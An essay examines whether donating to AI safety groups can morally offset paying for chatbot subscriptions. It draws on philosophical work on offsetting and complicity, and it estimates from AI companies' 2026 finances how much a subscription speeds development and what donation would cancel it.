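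Zabel doubts that offsetting helps even when the money goes to the best charity, because it trains people to look for harms they caused themselves. In AI safety, that could lead people to give too little. A donor who asks how much harm her chatbot does may stop at $20 a month and feel she has made up for it. If she asked how much she could afford to give to reduce a risk she thinks might kill everyone, she would probably give more.

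## The case that the donation does not make the payment right

Zabel and Nanda think offsets use money and attention badly. Another objection would apply even to a donor who gave the right amount to the best charity. Paying a company to build something dangerous may be wrong, and donating afterwards may do nothing to change that.

John and colleagues illustrate this with Marvin, who enjoys arson. He burns down a house with a family of six inside, knowing that this is wrong. He then gives a large sum to an organisation that improves the fire safety of new buildings in low-income countries, preventing at least as many similar deaths as he caused. Marvin has plainly acted wrongly despite the gift. But a passenger who flies to Thailand and pays for tree planting seems to do the same kind of thing. She causes harm, prevents a similar amount of similar harm, and hopes that this makes the flight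 permissible. Someone who pays OpenAI and gives to MIRI seems to do the same.

### Offsetting a murder

The same problem appears in *Ethics Offsets*, Scott Alexander's 2015 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander sees nothing wrong with offsetting a flight, but he struggles to say why the reasoning would not extend to murder. He takes an estimate that global health charities save one life per $3,340 on average, multiplies it by 100 to be safe, and imagines a millionaire who donates $334,000 and kills a man he dislikes.

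The millionaire can answer the obvious objections to the killing by spending more money. The police will waste time on the case, so he makes them a large gift. The neighbours will be afraid, so he pays their taxes. If saving strangers abroad seems a poor exchange, he can save ten local people instead. Alexander's best remaining objection is that the killer crosses a line that less scrupulous people might then cross without paying properly. Alexander suspects that the millionaire could offset that too.

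Askell sets out an argument that compares two worlds. In GOOD, a person doesn't eat a steak. In OFFSET, the person eats it and makes a donation that does more good than the steak does harm. If GOOD is permissible and OFFSET contains at least as much well-being, then OFFSET seems permissible too. But nothing in the argument depends on steak, so it also seems to permit theft and torture when they are offset.

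She offers three replies to people who judge acts by the harm they do. First, the worse an act is, the less likely it is that doing it and compensating for it is the best option. Second, a society where people routinely harmed one another and paid for it would be terrible to live in. Third, a person who gets used to offsetting will probably do more harm than one who tries to behave well. She concludes that people may offset trivial wrongs at most. It still troubles her that these replies depend on how the world happens to be, because a harm-based theory could then allow someone to offset a grave wrong in unusual circumstances.

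It is hard to say whether an AI subscription counts as trivial on her view. The sum is small and so is the chance that it makes a difference, but the possible harm is the death of everyone.

Alexander replied to her in *Axiology, Morality, Law* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). Axiology, the study of what is good, compares states of the world. By that measure, murdering a neighbour is about as bad as failing to give the money that would save a child's life, since each leaves one more person dead. Morality treats them very differently. Alexander sees morality as a set of rules simple enough for people to follow, which let members of a community trust one another. He argues that people can offset the damage they do to the world, but not a breach of the moral rules. Emitting carbon makes the world worse without breaking any rule that others rely on, whereas murder breaks one.

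This handles some cases better than Askell's distinction between trivial and serious wrongs. Alexander does not object to a power plant that emits a million tons of carbon a year if its builder prevents 1.1 million tons elsewhere, but he would object to someone who spat in a stranger's face and then gave to a fund against spitting, although spitting does far less damage.

By Alexander's test, a subscriber can probably offset, because no accepted rule forbids paying for a chatbot and few people would trust a colleague less for having ChatGPT. But the test relies on the rules a community already has. Alexander lets people offset meat partly because there are no bonds of trust between humans and animals, and animals had no say in that. People who live far from the AI companies' customers, or who haven't been born, also have little say in the customers' norms. Alexander himself notes that campaigners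 may be trying to create a norm against eating meat, and that a meat eater gets in their way even if he offsets the harm to animals. Campaigners for an AI boycott could say the same of subscribers. Alexander admits his account is hand-wavy, and he would accept even a murder if the benefit were as large as curing cancer forever.

### Four kinds of offset

John and colleagues classify offsets by what happens to the victim. In their example, Hiroki drops a brick over Gemma's foot. The last column of the table applies their classification to AI subscriptions.

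| Kind of offset | What Hiroki does | What a subscriber would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevention | Catches the brick before it lands | Remove the extra danger for everyone the payment endangers |
| Compensatory | Breaks her foot, then pays her hospital bills and helps around the house | Benefit the people the payment harms |
| Non-compensatory, on-target | Breaks her foot, then gives to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet | Protect other people from similar harm |
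| Non-compensatory, off-target | Breaks her foot, then gives to UNICEF | Help other people in some different way, such as buying malaria nets |

Under most moral theories that don't judge acts purely by results, an offset can make the original act permissible only by preventing the harm. Hiroki owes Gemma compensation for breaking her foot and would wrong her again by refusing it, but paying it doesn't make it all right to have broken her foot. Compensation would also be useless in the catastrophe that worries Ladish and Dickens, because nobody would be left to receive it.

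Helping somebody else does even less for Gemma. John and colleagues mention one exception, taken from the philosopher Victor Tadros. If two people have each wronged somebody, and each can more easily compensate the other's victim, they may have to swap duties. Subscribers who donate have no such arrangement, because nobody has in return taken on a duty to the people the subscribers endanger.

People tend to find on-target offsets more respectable than off-target ones. John and colleagues suggest that, apart from the signal it sends, an on-target gift may help a person take a more respectful attitude towards the victims, which might make the act less seriously wrong. They don't think that similarity alone can matter, or that helping some victims of climate change repays others in the same loose group.

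Several philosophers, including Broome and MacAskill, have described carbon offsets as harm prevention, arguing that removing as much carbon as you emit leaves nobody worse off. John and colleagues reply that weather is too chaotic for this to be true. Emitting carbon over the Atlantic in May and capturing the same amount in the Congo Basin in June changes where and when later storms form, so some people lose homes they would otherwise have kept. John and colleagues therefore put carbon offsets in the same category as Marvin's gift.

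### The impossibility result

John and colleagues go on to argue that any theory that allows non-compensatory offsets has to accept something implausible. They state five principles, each of which is hard to deny:

1. Minimal offsetting: there is at least one wrong act that an on-target gift to other people makes permissible.
2. No extreme offsets: there is at least one wrong act that no possible gift would make permissible.
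3. Non-arbitrariness: if some gift can offset a wrong act, then some gift, perhaps a larger one, can offset an act that is only negligibly worse.
4. Transitivity: if act A is no less wrong than act B, and B is no less wrong than C, then A is no less wrong than C.
5. Deontic density: if one wrong act is noticeably worse than another, there is a possible act whose seriousness lies between them. ("Deontic" means having to do with duty.)

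The proof builds a ladder of wrong acts. They suggest one that runs from a paper cut to murder, where the steps between are acts with a growing chance of killing someone. A simplified version goes like this:

1. Suppose that an act with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a stranger is wrong, and that a gift which makes other people safer can offset it. That is an instance of minimal offsetting.
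2. Line up a series of acts, each a negligible amount worse than the one before. The next act has a two-in-a-million chance of killing, then three in a million, and so on up to certain death. Density guarantees that there are enough steps, and transitivity keeps them in order.
3. By non-arbitrariness, if some gift can offset the act on one step, some gift can offset the act on the next. After 999,999 steps, some gift can offset a certain killing.
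4. Continue the series to acts as bad as you like, and a gift can offset any of them. That contradicts the principle that some acts are beyond offsetting.

The ladder fits subscriptions rather well, because TheoC's complaint was that each one adds a tiny chance of an enormous number of deaths.

John and colleagues would give up minimal offsetting, so that nobody can make a wrong act permissible by helping other people. On this view, everyone who relies on a donation to justify an otherwise wrong flight acts wrongly. They think this is easier to accept than it looks. Few people believe that punching a colleague becomes acceptable if you then give a large sum to an anti-bullying charity, and they suspect that flights seem different because the victims are poor, anonymous or not yet born. They also think people confuse two judgements. A passenger may well have a duty to donate after flying,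 but it doesn't follow that she did nothing wrong by flying.

A defender of offsets has to reject one of the other four principles. Rejecting "no extreme offsets" means accepting that Marvin could do nothing wrong if he gave enough. This is true even if nobody could afford the gift, since the principle covers any possible gift. Rejecting transitivity seems unmotivated, because the seriousness of wrongs appears to behave like an ordinary quantity.

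Rejecting density is more tempting. On what John and colleagues call a clump theory, murder belongs to a different class from lesser wrongs, which would explain why people can offset a flight but not a killing. But the theory has trouble with acts that only risk killing someone. If any chance of killing put an act in the murder class, many ordinary acts would be gravely wrong. If the class included only acts above some probability of killing, an act just above that threshold would be far worse than one just below it, and it is hard to see why.

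Non-arbitrariness is probably the easiest to give up. The argument resembles the old puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, yet eventually no heap is left. Most people decide that heaps exist but the word "heap" has a blurred edge. A defender could similarly say that wrongs one can offset shade into wrongs one can't. John and colleagues would ask for a principled reason to draw the line anywhere. The reply also doesn't help a subscriber much, because if she thinks her payment helps to endanger everybody, she can't easily tell which side of a blurred line it falls on.

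Alexander mostly avoids the problem because he holds that emitting carbon breaks no moral rule. On that view, a carbon offset has no wrong to remove, and he can reject minimal offsetting without condemning passengers who offset. A defender of subscription offsets could say the same about a $20 payment, but would then have to stop claiming that the donation makes the payment right.

### Kantian duties and church indulgences

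Immanuel Kant held that you must always treat each person as an end and never merely as a means. Foerster points out that on this view a gift to one person can't change whether you treated another person properly. If a payment fails to treat somebody as an end, also donating to MIRI doesn't change that.

He finds one exception. Kant thought that some duties, such as the duty not to lie, apply all the time, while the duty to help others only requires you to help sometimes. Suppose you must help either Gail or Ben but needn't help both. Helping Gail then makes it permissible to ignore Ben, which would otherwise be wrong. This exception could cover a subscriber who had only failed to help, but not one who believes that her payment actively endangers people.

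But the Kantian objection applies better to Marvin than to her. Foerster says a person can never offset a breach of the duty not to harm others intentionally. Someone who pays for a chatbot doesn't intend to hurt anybody, and she doesn't use the people at risk as a means to anything. A Kantian could still accuse her of disregarding them, but that is harder to establish.

Critics have long compared offsets to indulgences. According to John and colleagues, until 1567 the Catholic Church let sinners avoid divine punishment for past sins by donating or doing good deeds. The political philosopher Robert Goodin used the comparison in his 1994 article *Selling Environmental Indulgences* to criticize schemes that let polluters pay to pollute. Michael Sandel, another political philosopher, argued in 1997 that trading in pollution permits removes the stigma that pollution deserves. In his view, a fine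 marks pollution as wrong, while a fee makes it just a cost of doing business. The LessWrong user nem treated harm much like such a cost when proposing to count a matching donation as part of the cost of GPT-4.

Sandel objects to what such schemes do to people's attitudes, so his complaint doesn't prove that a particular donation fails. The philosopher Neil Levy, in a post for Oxford's practical ethics blog, mentions the comparison with indulgences but thinks offsetting has a lot going for it. People who believe in strict duties could exclude acts such as assault from offsetting. The only commenter on his post quoted a Gilbert and Sullivan baronet who has to commit a crime every day, and who steals a child and then builds an orphan asylum.

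Chan and Crummett (2019), in *Moral Indulgences*, discuss people who do something wrong and make up for it with a good act that goes beyond duty and does more good than the wrong did harm. They accept some of these indulgences and reject others. Polluting more than your fair share and then buying a large carbon offset seems permissible to them, but murdering one person and saving two others does not. They explain the difference by asking whether everybody could act on the same principle.

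*Ethics Offsets* describes an offset that has trouble passing this test. A meat eater who pays for adverts that convert other people to vegetarianism may do far more for animals than he would by giving up meat. But if every meat eater did this, there would be nobody left to convert. Alexander fixes the principle by requiring a donor to be 90% sure of converting at least two other people. Nobody could be that sure once the adverts had saturated the public.

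Every AI subscriber could match the price of their subscription with a donation. That would be a good rule only if safety organisations could turn so much extra money into enough protection. If they couldn't, a revised rule would allow people to pay for a subscription only while extra donations were still effective.

Even if a donation can't make the payment right, Foerster thinks it can stop the payment from making the subscriber a worse person. On one account of moral worth that he uses, an act earns praise to the extent that the person does it for the reasons that make it good. Someone who gives $20 to MIRI only to keep a clean record therefore earns little praise to set against the blame for paying, while someone who gives because she doesn't want to leave other people in more danger earns more. An offsetter whose motives are mostly selfish would need to do something exceptional, such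 as Foerster's example of donating a kidney to a stranger, for which even 5% of the full credit is a lot.

### Complicity and refusal

The worry is that a subscriber is complicit, meaning that she shares responsibility for dangerous AI because she helps others build it. Alexander describes a similar case in which a tourist wants to see the sights of an oppressive country but fears that his spending will prop up the dictatorship. The tourist goes, and donates enough to the regime's opponents and victims that he is confident the oppressed people would rather he both visit and donate than do neither. Alexander considers this entirely legitimate.

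Whether a gift to the regime's opposition ends the tourist's complicity depends on what complicity is. If it is about the difference he makes, a large enough gift can cancel it, because the regime ends up no stronger than if he had stayed at home. If it means taking part, the gift doesn't help. Somebody who drives the getaway car and later pays for the bank's new alarm has still taken part in the robbery. On that view, a person who pays both OpenAI and MIRI takes part in both projects, and only cancelling her subscription ends her part in OpenAI's.

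Alexander's test is attractive because it asks what the victims would want, but it lets them choose only between both acts and neither. They would presumably prefer the donation without the trip. One commenter on *Ethics Offsets* said that a traveller who will donate only if he takes the trip is negotiating with himself. Another recalled the philosopher G. A. Cohen's example of a kidnapper. Parents ought to pay him to get their child back, but he can't defend his demand by pointing out that children should be with their parents. Someone who says she will donate $20 to AI safety only if she can keep ChatGPT is in a slightly similar position. Alexander answered that without some limit, people would have to spend their whole income on offsets.

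An offset usually fails to address what bothers people who refuse to pay. adekcz, who cancelled ChatGPT in 2024, wrote that paying OpenAI might be the most horrific act that many people worried about AI regularly commit. When a reader suggested offsetting instead, a commenter who appears to be adekcz replied that this was dangerously close to the reasoning of an animal activist who eats factory-farmed meat because it saves time for helping animals. The commenter added that the numbers might work out, but a broader view of ethics would discourage it. The reader answered that eating an animal may be wrong in itself, whereas a payment to OpenAI matters only through its effect on the risk of catastrophe, so a large enough donation could reverse that effect "without moral complication". This is a good answer if complicity depends on the difference a payment makes, but it does not address the view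 that taking part is enough to make someone complicit.

The person who wrote that reply had moved to Claude, so they were refusing to pay only one company. *Why I don't use generative AI* (2026) rejects the technology entirely, out of concern about users' influence on others. It argues that people feel drawn to use these tools when they hear their peers say how useful they are, and that even a perfectly ethical user adds to that pull. The author doesn't want to be complicit in somebody else starting to send $200 to a harmful corporation. A private donation to a safety organisation would not change that influence.

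On 9 September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a public boycott of generative AI. Marcus (2026), who doesn't worry much about extinction, says in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* that the leading companies are knowingly doing something irreversible and dangerous without the public's consent, and that they have no serious plan for reducing the risks. Donating to safety research can fund more of it, but doesn't give the companies the public's consent.

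It is hard to tell how many people hold views like these. The organisers of QuitGPT claimed more than 2.5 million supporters, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, but their count includes people who only shared news of the boycott. Bregman, one of the boycott's best-known advocates, uses AI every day. Complete refusal may also be impossible. Another reader told adekcz that thousands of people in the supply chains of ordinary goods have subscriptions, so anyone who buys those goods funds OpenAI indirectly. Still, buying bread from a baker who uses ChatGPT is different from choosing to pay for ChatGPT yourself.

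### Arson or a car journey

Marvin wants the house to burn, and his fire is certain to kill without anyone else's help. A subscriber who pays $20 would be glad if her money did no harm. Her payment adds at most a minute chance of death, and it does harm only if investors, executives and engineers all choose to contribute. In these respects it is more like driving to the shops, which puts strangers at a small risk that hardly anyone thinks a driver has to justify.

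It matters much less that the subscriber can't name a victim. John and colleagues imagine a machine with a single button that kills a randomly chosen person in a nearby town, through a mechanism too complicated to follow. Pressing the button clearly harms somebody, even though nobody can predict whom or trace how, so a harm can be indirect and inscrutable. But the machine contains no people who could decide to stop it, so the example doesn't show that a subscriber is responsible for what investors and engineers do.

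The case for comparing her to Marvin starts from what she believes. Selling petrol to a stranger isn't arson, but selling it to Marvin after he has explained his plans is different. AI companies openly say they intend to build more powerful systems, and the people who consider offsets think those systems might kill everyone. They also can't justify themselves the way drivers can. Most people at risk from traffic also benefit from roads, and drivers expose one another to similar dangers. FOX 4 put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million, about one person in nine, but everyone else would be in the same danger from a catastrophe.

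On balance the payment still looks more like a car journey than arson, mainly because it adds so little risk and does so through so many other people's choices. But that doesn't support the claim that a donation makes it right. A careful driver has done nothing wrong and needs no offset, while an offset doesn't justify arson. For the claim to hold, the payment would have to be wrong by itself but right with the donation.

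Foerster wrote the note *Carbon offsetting* because readers thought his paper on moral offsetting was about carbon. In it, he compares carbon offsetting to fixing a car's brakes. Driving with bad brakes is wrong, but driving is permissible once they are fixed, because the repair prevents the drive from being harmful rather than producing a benefit that outweighs the harm. He thinks carbon offsets also prevent harm, so he rejects the comparison with indulgences.

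John and colleagues deny that carbon offsets prevent the harm. Baras (2022), in *Carbon Offsetting*, goes further. He denies that emitting and offsetting has the same net result as not emitting, and he also denies that only the net result matters morally. If he is right about what matters, a subscriber could return the total danger to its previous level and still not be in the same moral position as someone who never paid. If he is wrong, her donation could work like the repair, but only if it removed the danger her payment added for the people it put at risk. A donation that made other people safer would be more like Marvin's.

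## How much a subscription speeds up AI development

The danger a payment adds depends partly on how much sooner it leads companies to build more powerful systems. When Dickens made his estimate in 2025, outsiders mostly had to guess at the companies' finances. Anthropic has since published detailed accounts because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from unnamed press sources.

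### What the companies earn and spend

From July to September 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to the amended prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It therefore spent about $17.5 billion. Subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, or 21% of revenue, in the first nine months of the year, according to the research firm Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. That includes seats businesses buy for their staff, so the share from individuals on a $20 plan is probably smaller.

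The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* carries a Bloomberg report that relies on one unnamed person, and OpenAI declined to comment. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relays other press accounts of the same investor presentation, including an operating loss of $10.9 billion and about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers. The best evidence on consumer revenue is a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in the Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). He said that most of the company's revenue now comes from business customers, so consumers account for less than half.

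| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion (company filing) | $10 billion (press, unnamed source) |
| Consumer share | Probably under 21% (from company filing) | Under half (company statement) |
| Operating costs, same quarter | $17.5 billion (company filing) | About $21 billion (press, unnamed source) |
| Money raised | $141.1 billion by September (company filing), about $105 billion in November (press) | $11 billion so far in the current round (press) |
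| Valuation | $1.5 trillion at the offer price (press) | $1.25 trillion (press, unnamed source) |
| Valuation divided by four times the quarter's revenue | 22 | 31 |

The two columns are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* reports that investors who ignored this difference had put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion in September, instead of about $50 billion. OpenAI's costs may also be higher than the table suggests, because the reported loss seems to leave out some items, perhaps including shares given to employees.

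### From a payment to a training run

A subscriber's money could reach model training directly, if the company spends it on research, or through investors, as in Dickens's chain of harm.

Figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* show where an average dollar of Anthropic's revenue went in the first half of 2026. About 15 cents went to computing for paying customers, and another 19 cents went to marketing and fees to partners such as cloud platforms. That left 66 cents for everything else, and Anthropic spent at least 36 cents per dollar of revenue on computing for training, research and its own use of Claude. Over the first nine months, it spent $1.04 for every dollar it earned.

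A company's average spending is a poor guide to what it does with an extra dollar, though. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so another $240 a year from one subscriber could go unspent. OpenAI spends about two dollars for each dollar it earns, so an extra dollar reduces the amount it must raise from investors. Direct spending therefore probably matters more at OpenAI.

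Dickens bases his price for an offset on how subscriptions affect fundraising, and recent figures allow a rough check of that effect. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion in October 2026. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $1.5 trillion in November, or about $16 for each new dollar of annual revenue. In each of its three 2026 funding rounds, the company raised 7% to 8% of its valuation. At those rates, a subscriber who adds $240 to annual revenue adds about $3,800 to the valuation and, at 7%, about $270 to the next funding round.

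This probably overstates the effect, because better models attract both customers and investors. Current revenue may also matter less than expectations, as Dickens allowed. OpenAI has less revenue and much larger losses than Anthropic, yet investors value each dollar of its revenue more highly, though the difference in accounting may explain some of the gap.

Investors seem to respond somewhat to AI companies' revenue. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4% on news that its growth had slowed, though people already knew that the company had been through a difficult period. Shares in Nvidia, Oracle and other AI-related companies fell after investors learned that they had overestimated OpenAI's revenue.

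Investors' enthusiasm can also quickly increase how much money a company raises. Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November. A day later it sold about 956 million at $83. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts the expected proceeds at $79.4 billion, about $20 billion more than the original plan would have raised at the middle of the price range. However, a company can raise more money than it knows how to spend.

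### What limits training now

A lack of money does not seem to be holding Anthropic back at present. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, the company's cash in June, excluding short-term investments, equaled 80% of all the capital it had ever raised.

Computing power is scarcer. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand from customers than it can serve. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's revenue had tracked its available computing power for three years and that more computing power would have brought faster growth, according to ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans*.

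Anthropic can still buy some computing power at short notice. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, at significantly higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts, and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* quotes the company as expecting this spending to keep increasing in the near term. But Anthropic has $131.8 billion, so if more capacity were readily available at a price worth paying, it could already have bought it without another subscriber's money.

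A shortage of chips is hard to separate from a shortage of electricity or buildings. Friar measures OpenAI's computing capacity by the power it draws, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, whereas Anthropic lists its contracts in dollars. Buildings matter in one of those contracts, with the cloud company Lambda, because either side can cancel $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not secure the lease on a facility in time.

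Revenue probably has more influence on the capacity Anthropic orders for later years. The company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and its commitments come to about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due in the 12 months from September. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals alone would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, which is about 1.5 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Managers sign such contracts based on the income they expect, and they judge that partly from each year's subscriptions. A subscription paid today might therefore do little for the model now in training and slightly more for one trained in 2028.

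Anthropic has also warned that it may "imminently" meet its definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. If models take over more of the research, progress will probably depend more on how much computing power a company can buy, so a dollar of revenue would speed up development more than it does now.

Safety concerns also limit the speed of AI development, and extra money doesn't relax that limit while it lasts. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. When Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to train and release new systems. OpenAI cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after deciding that the model did not meet its safety standards, though cancelling a launch restricts sales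 more than training.

No one knows how long such pauses will last. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down much unless the rest of the industry does too. A company that keeps collecting subscription revenue during a pause also has more to spend when the pause ends.

### Subscribers who cost more than they pay

Some people argue that a subscription cannot help an AI company because the company loses money on it. The semiconductor analysts SemiAnalysis made the best-known measurement of how much usage subscription plans allow, by running long coding tasks until they hit the limits. According to *AI's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a blog post that takes the result from the journalist Ed Zitron, a subscriber on a $200-a-month plan could use tokens with a list price of $8,000 a month from Anthropic, or $14,000 from OpenAI.

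These figures are based on list prices, so they don't show how much the companies lose. SemiAnalysis assumed that the companies charge four times what tokens cost to produce, which would put the cost of a fully used plan at $2,000 for Anthropic and $3,500 for OpenAI. Anthropic's later accounts make that assumption look reasonable, since serving customers took only about 15% of revenue, though the blog post calls it implausible. Even if tokens cost only 15% of their list price to produce, $8,000 of them would cost about $1,200, six times the price of the plan, so Anthropic almost certainly loses money on a subscriber who uses a plan to its limit.

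Most subscribers probably stay well below the limit. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving all its paying customers, including businesses that pay by the token, in the first half of 2026. If subscriptions made up 21% of its revenue in that period, as they did over nine months, they brought in about $3.4 billion. So Anthropic's subscribers as a group seem to have covered the cost of serving them, with money left over for research. This depends on how Anthropic divides its computing costs between customers and research, and OpenAI has published nothing comparable.

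A heavy user who does lose the company money might slow it down. Someone who pays $200 a month and costs $1,200 a month to serve loses the company $12,000 a year. The $2,400 they add to annual revenue adds only about $2,700 to the next fundraising at the earlier rates. They also use chips that researchers could have used. Anthropic runs its computing as a single pool for serving, training and research, but does not disclose how it divides the pool.

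But investors have often been willing to fund losses. Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for servers, was minus 94% in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. Its valuation then rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion in September. Investors apparently expected customers to become profitable later, and one reason to expect this is that subscribers form a habit while the company is losing money on them.

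Some of those customers now pay closer to full price. *AI's Affordability Crisis* quotes the head of a small company whose spending rose sevenfold on the first day after Anthropic started charging it per token. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Rolfes expects flat-rate subscriptions to disappear. An offsetter who takes comfort in being an unprofitable customer will probably not stay unprofitable. TheoC's point that using a model supplies training data also applies to her, whatever she pays.

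### Whether one buyer can change anything

AI companies make a few very large decisions about buying chips rather than ordering one more each time somebody subscribes, so one person's $20 a month may seem to affect none of those decisions.

Suppose a company orders another $24 million of computing for every 100,000 people who subscribe at $240 a year. Nearly all subscriptions have no effect on the order, but the one that brings the total to the next 100,000 causes the company to spend all $24 million. If a buyer doesn't know how close the total is to the next 100,000, her chance of causing the order is 1 in 100,000. The expected spending she causes is therefore $24 million divided by 100,000, or $240, the same as if the company spent each payment as it arrived.

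The same reasoning applies to the revenue investors see. Anthropic reports revenue in millions of dollars, and its third-quarter figure was $16,956 million. One subscriber's $60 almost certainly didn't change that figure, but it had about a 60-in-a-million chance of raising it by $1 million, so the expected increase was $60.

The result depends on not knowing how close the threshold is. If the buyer in the example learned more about the total, her expected effect would change:

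| What she knows about the total | Chance that she triggers the order | Expected spending she causes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 100,000 | $240 |
| The next order is between 1 and 1,000 subscribers away | 1 in 1,000 | $24,000 |
| The next order is at least 30,000 subscribers away | 0 | $0 |

A company's planning can also keep the total far from any threshold. For example, a company with 100 million subscribers might change its orders only if it misses its forecast by 5 million, when its forecasts are usually right to within about 1 million. If the change in the order would be worth $1.2 billion and forecast errors follow a normal distribution, one subscriber's expected effect is less than a cent.

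That seems a poor description of AI companies, because their forecasts are far off. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic expected revenue of $15.2 billion in 2026. Anthropic had earned more than twice that by the end of September. With errors that large, nobody can be confident that the total is far from a point where the company would change its plans, so the expected effect of one subscriber moves back towards the average.

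Replacement is probably a bigger problem for the argument. Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, so when a subscriber cancels, the company can sell the capacity she was using to somebody else. If other customers replace three-quarters of the lost revenue, her cancellation has a quarter of the expected effect. Less of the $20 is replaced when a light user cancels, because she frees very little capacity. A heavy user's capacity may bring in more if it goes to a customer who pays by the token.

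The relevant average must also cover only decisions made at the company's present size. The first few billion dollars may have sped up AI far more per dollar than the next few billion would, and while chips or safety concerns limit progress, extra money may not speed up AI at all.

This estimate assumes that if Anthropic spent 10% more for a year, powerful AI would arrive a month sooner. Nobody has established that figure, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. At its third-quarter pace, the company's operating costs are about $70 billion a year, so 10% is $7 billion. If a year of a $20-a-month subscription causes $160 of spending directly and $270 through fundraising, it brings powerful AI forward by about 0.16 seconds. With three-quarters replacement, it would be about 0.04 seconds. If Anthropic just saves the money, or if speeding up the safest company does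 good, there could be no harm.

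## How large a donation would cancel a subscription

A donor who knows how much her subscription speeds up AI still has to work out how much safety work would make up for it. Dickens follows a payment through to the companies' spending and asks what it would cost to undo the harm of that spending. A commenter started instead from the sizes of the safety and AI budgets, and told Jacob Watts that $10 a year would more than offset a $20-a-month subscription.

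### Dickens's model by hand

Dickens's model has four inputs. He gives a range for most of them, and the central values below are the geometric means of those ranges (10% for a range of 5% to 20%, for example).

| Input | Dickens's estimate | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation a company gains per dollar of revenue | From "hardly at all" to $36, with $7 typical for a start-up | $7 |
| Share of its valuation a company raises and spends | 5% to 20% | 10% |
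| Frontier AI companies' spending in 2026 | $66 billion | $66 billion |
| Cost of cancelling all the harm they do | 10 to 100 times the $30 million to $100 million a year spent on AI safety | $1.7 billion |

For a $20-a-month subscription, the five steps go like this:

1. The subscriber pays $240 a year.
2. At $7 per dollar of revenue, the company's valuation rises by $1,680.
3. The company raises 10% of that and spends it, so its spending rises by $168.
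4. $168 is about 2.5 billionths of $66 billion, so the subscriber causes that share of the harm.
5. The same share of $1.7 billion is $4.41.

The offset therefore costs 1.8 cents per dollar of subscription. By comparing one share with another, Dickens avoids estimating how much each dollar raises the risk of catastrophe or how much of the companies' spending goes to research on new models.

His own model gave a median of 6 cents and a mean of 87 cents. He wrote it in Squiggle, a programming language for calculations with uncertain numbers. By default, a range such as "5% to 20%" in Squiggle represents a lognormal distribution, in which the number has a 90% chance of falling inside the range and is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it.

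The ranges in the post don't explain the difference. Even with every input set to the value in its range that makes an offset most expensive, the price would be only $1.09 per dollar, so 87 cents is close to the worst case. Treating each range as a lognormal curve, with $36 as the upper end for valuation, gives a median of 1.8 cents and a mean of about 4.5 cents. At least one input in the model must therefore be higher or much more uncertain than the post suggests. The most likely one is the cost of cancelling the harm, since Dickens says he has "no clue" what it is.

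The $66 billion also looks wrong. Dickens lists $13 billion raised by Anthropic in 2025, $40 billion by OpenAI and perhaps $10 billion by xAI, a total of $63 billion. He assumes these companies account for half of the industry's spending and the money will last 18 months. That implies $126 billion over 18 months, or $84 billion a year. Using $84 billion would cut every price by about a fifth, taking the mean from 87 cents to 68 cents. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs.

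### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

Suppose there is a 90% chance that offsetting a dollar costs 6 cents and a 10% chance that it costs $8.16. The median cost is 6 cents, but the unlikely, expensive case raises the mean to 87 cents. Dickens interprets his result in this way, since he thinks a subscription probably does only a little harm but might do a lot.

If the model's results roughly follow a lognormal curve with that mean and median, a donor who gives 6 cents per dollar of subscription spending has an even chance of cancelling the harm, and one who gives a dollar has about an 89% chance. Dickens's 1:1 ratio is therefore reasonable for someone who wants to be fairly confident of giving enough.

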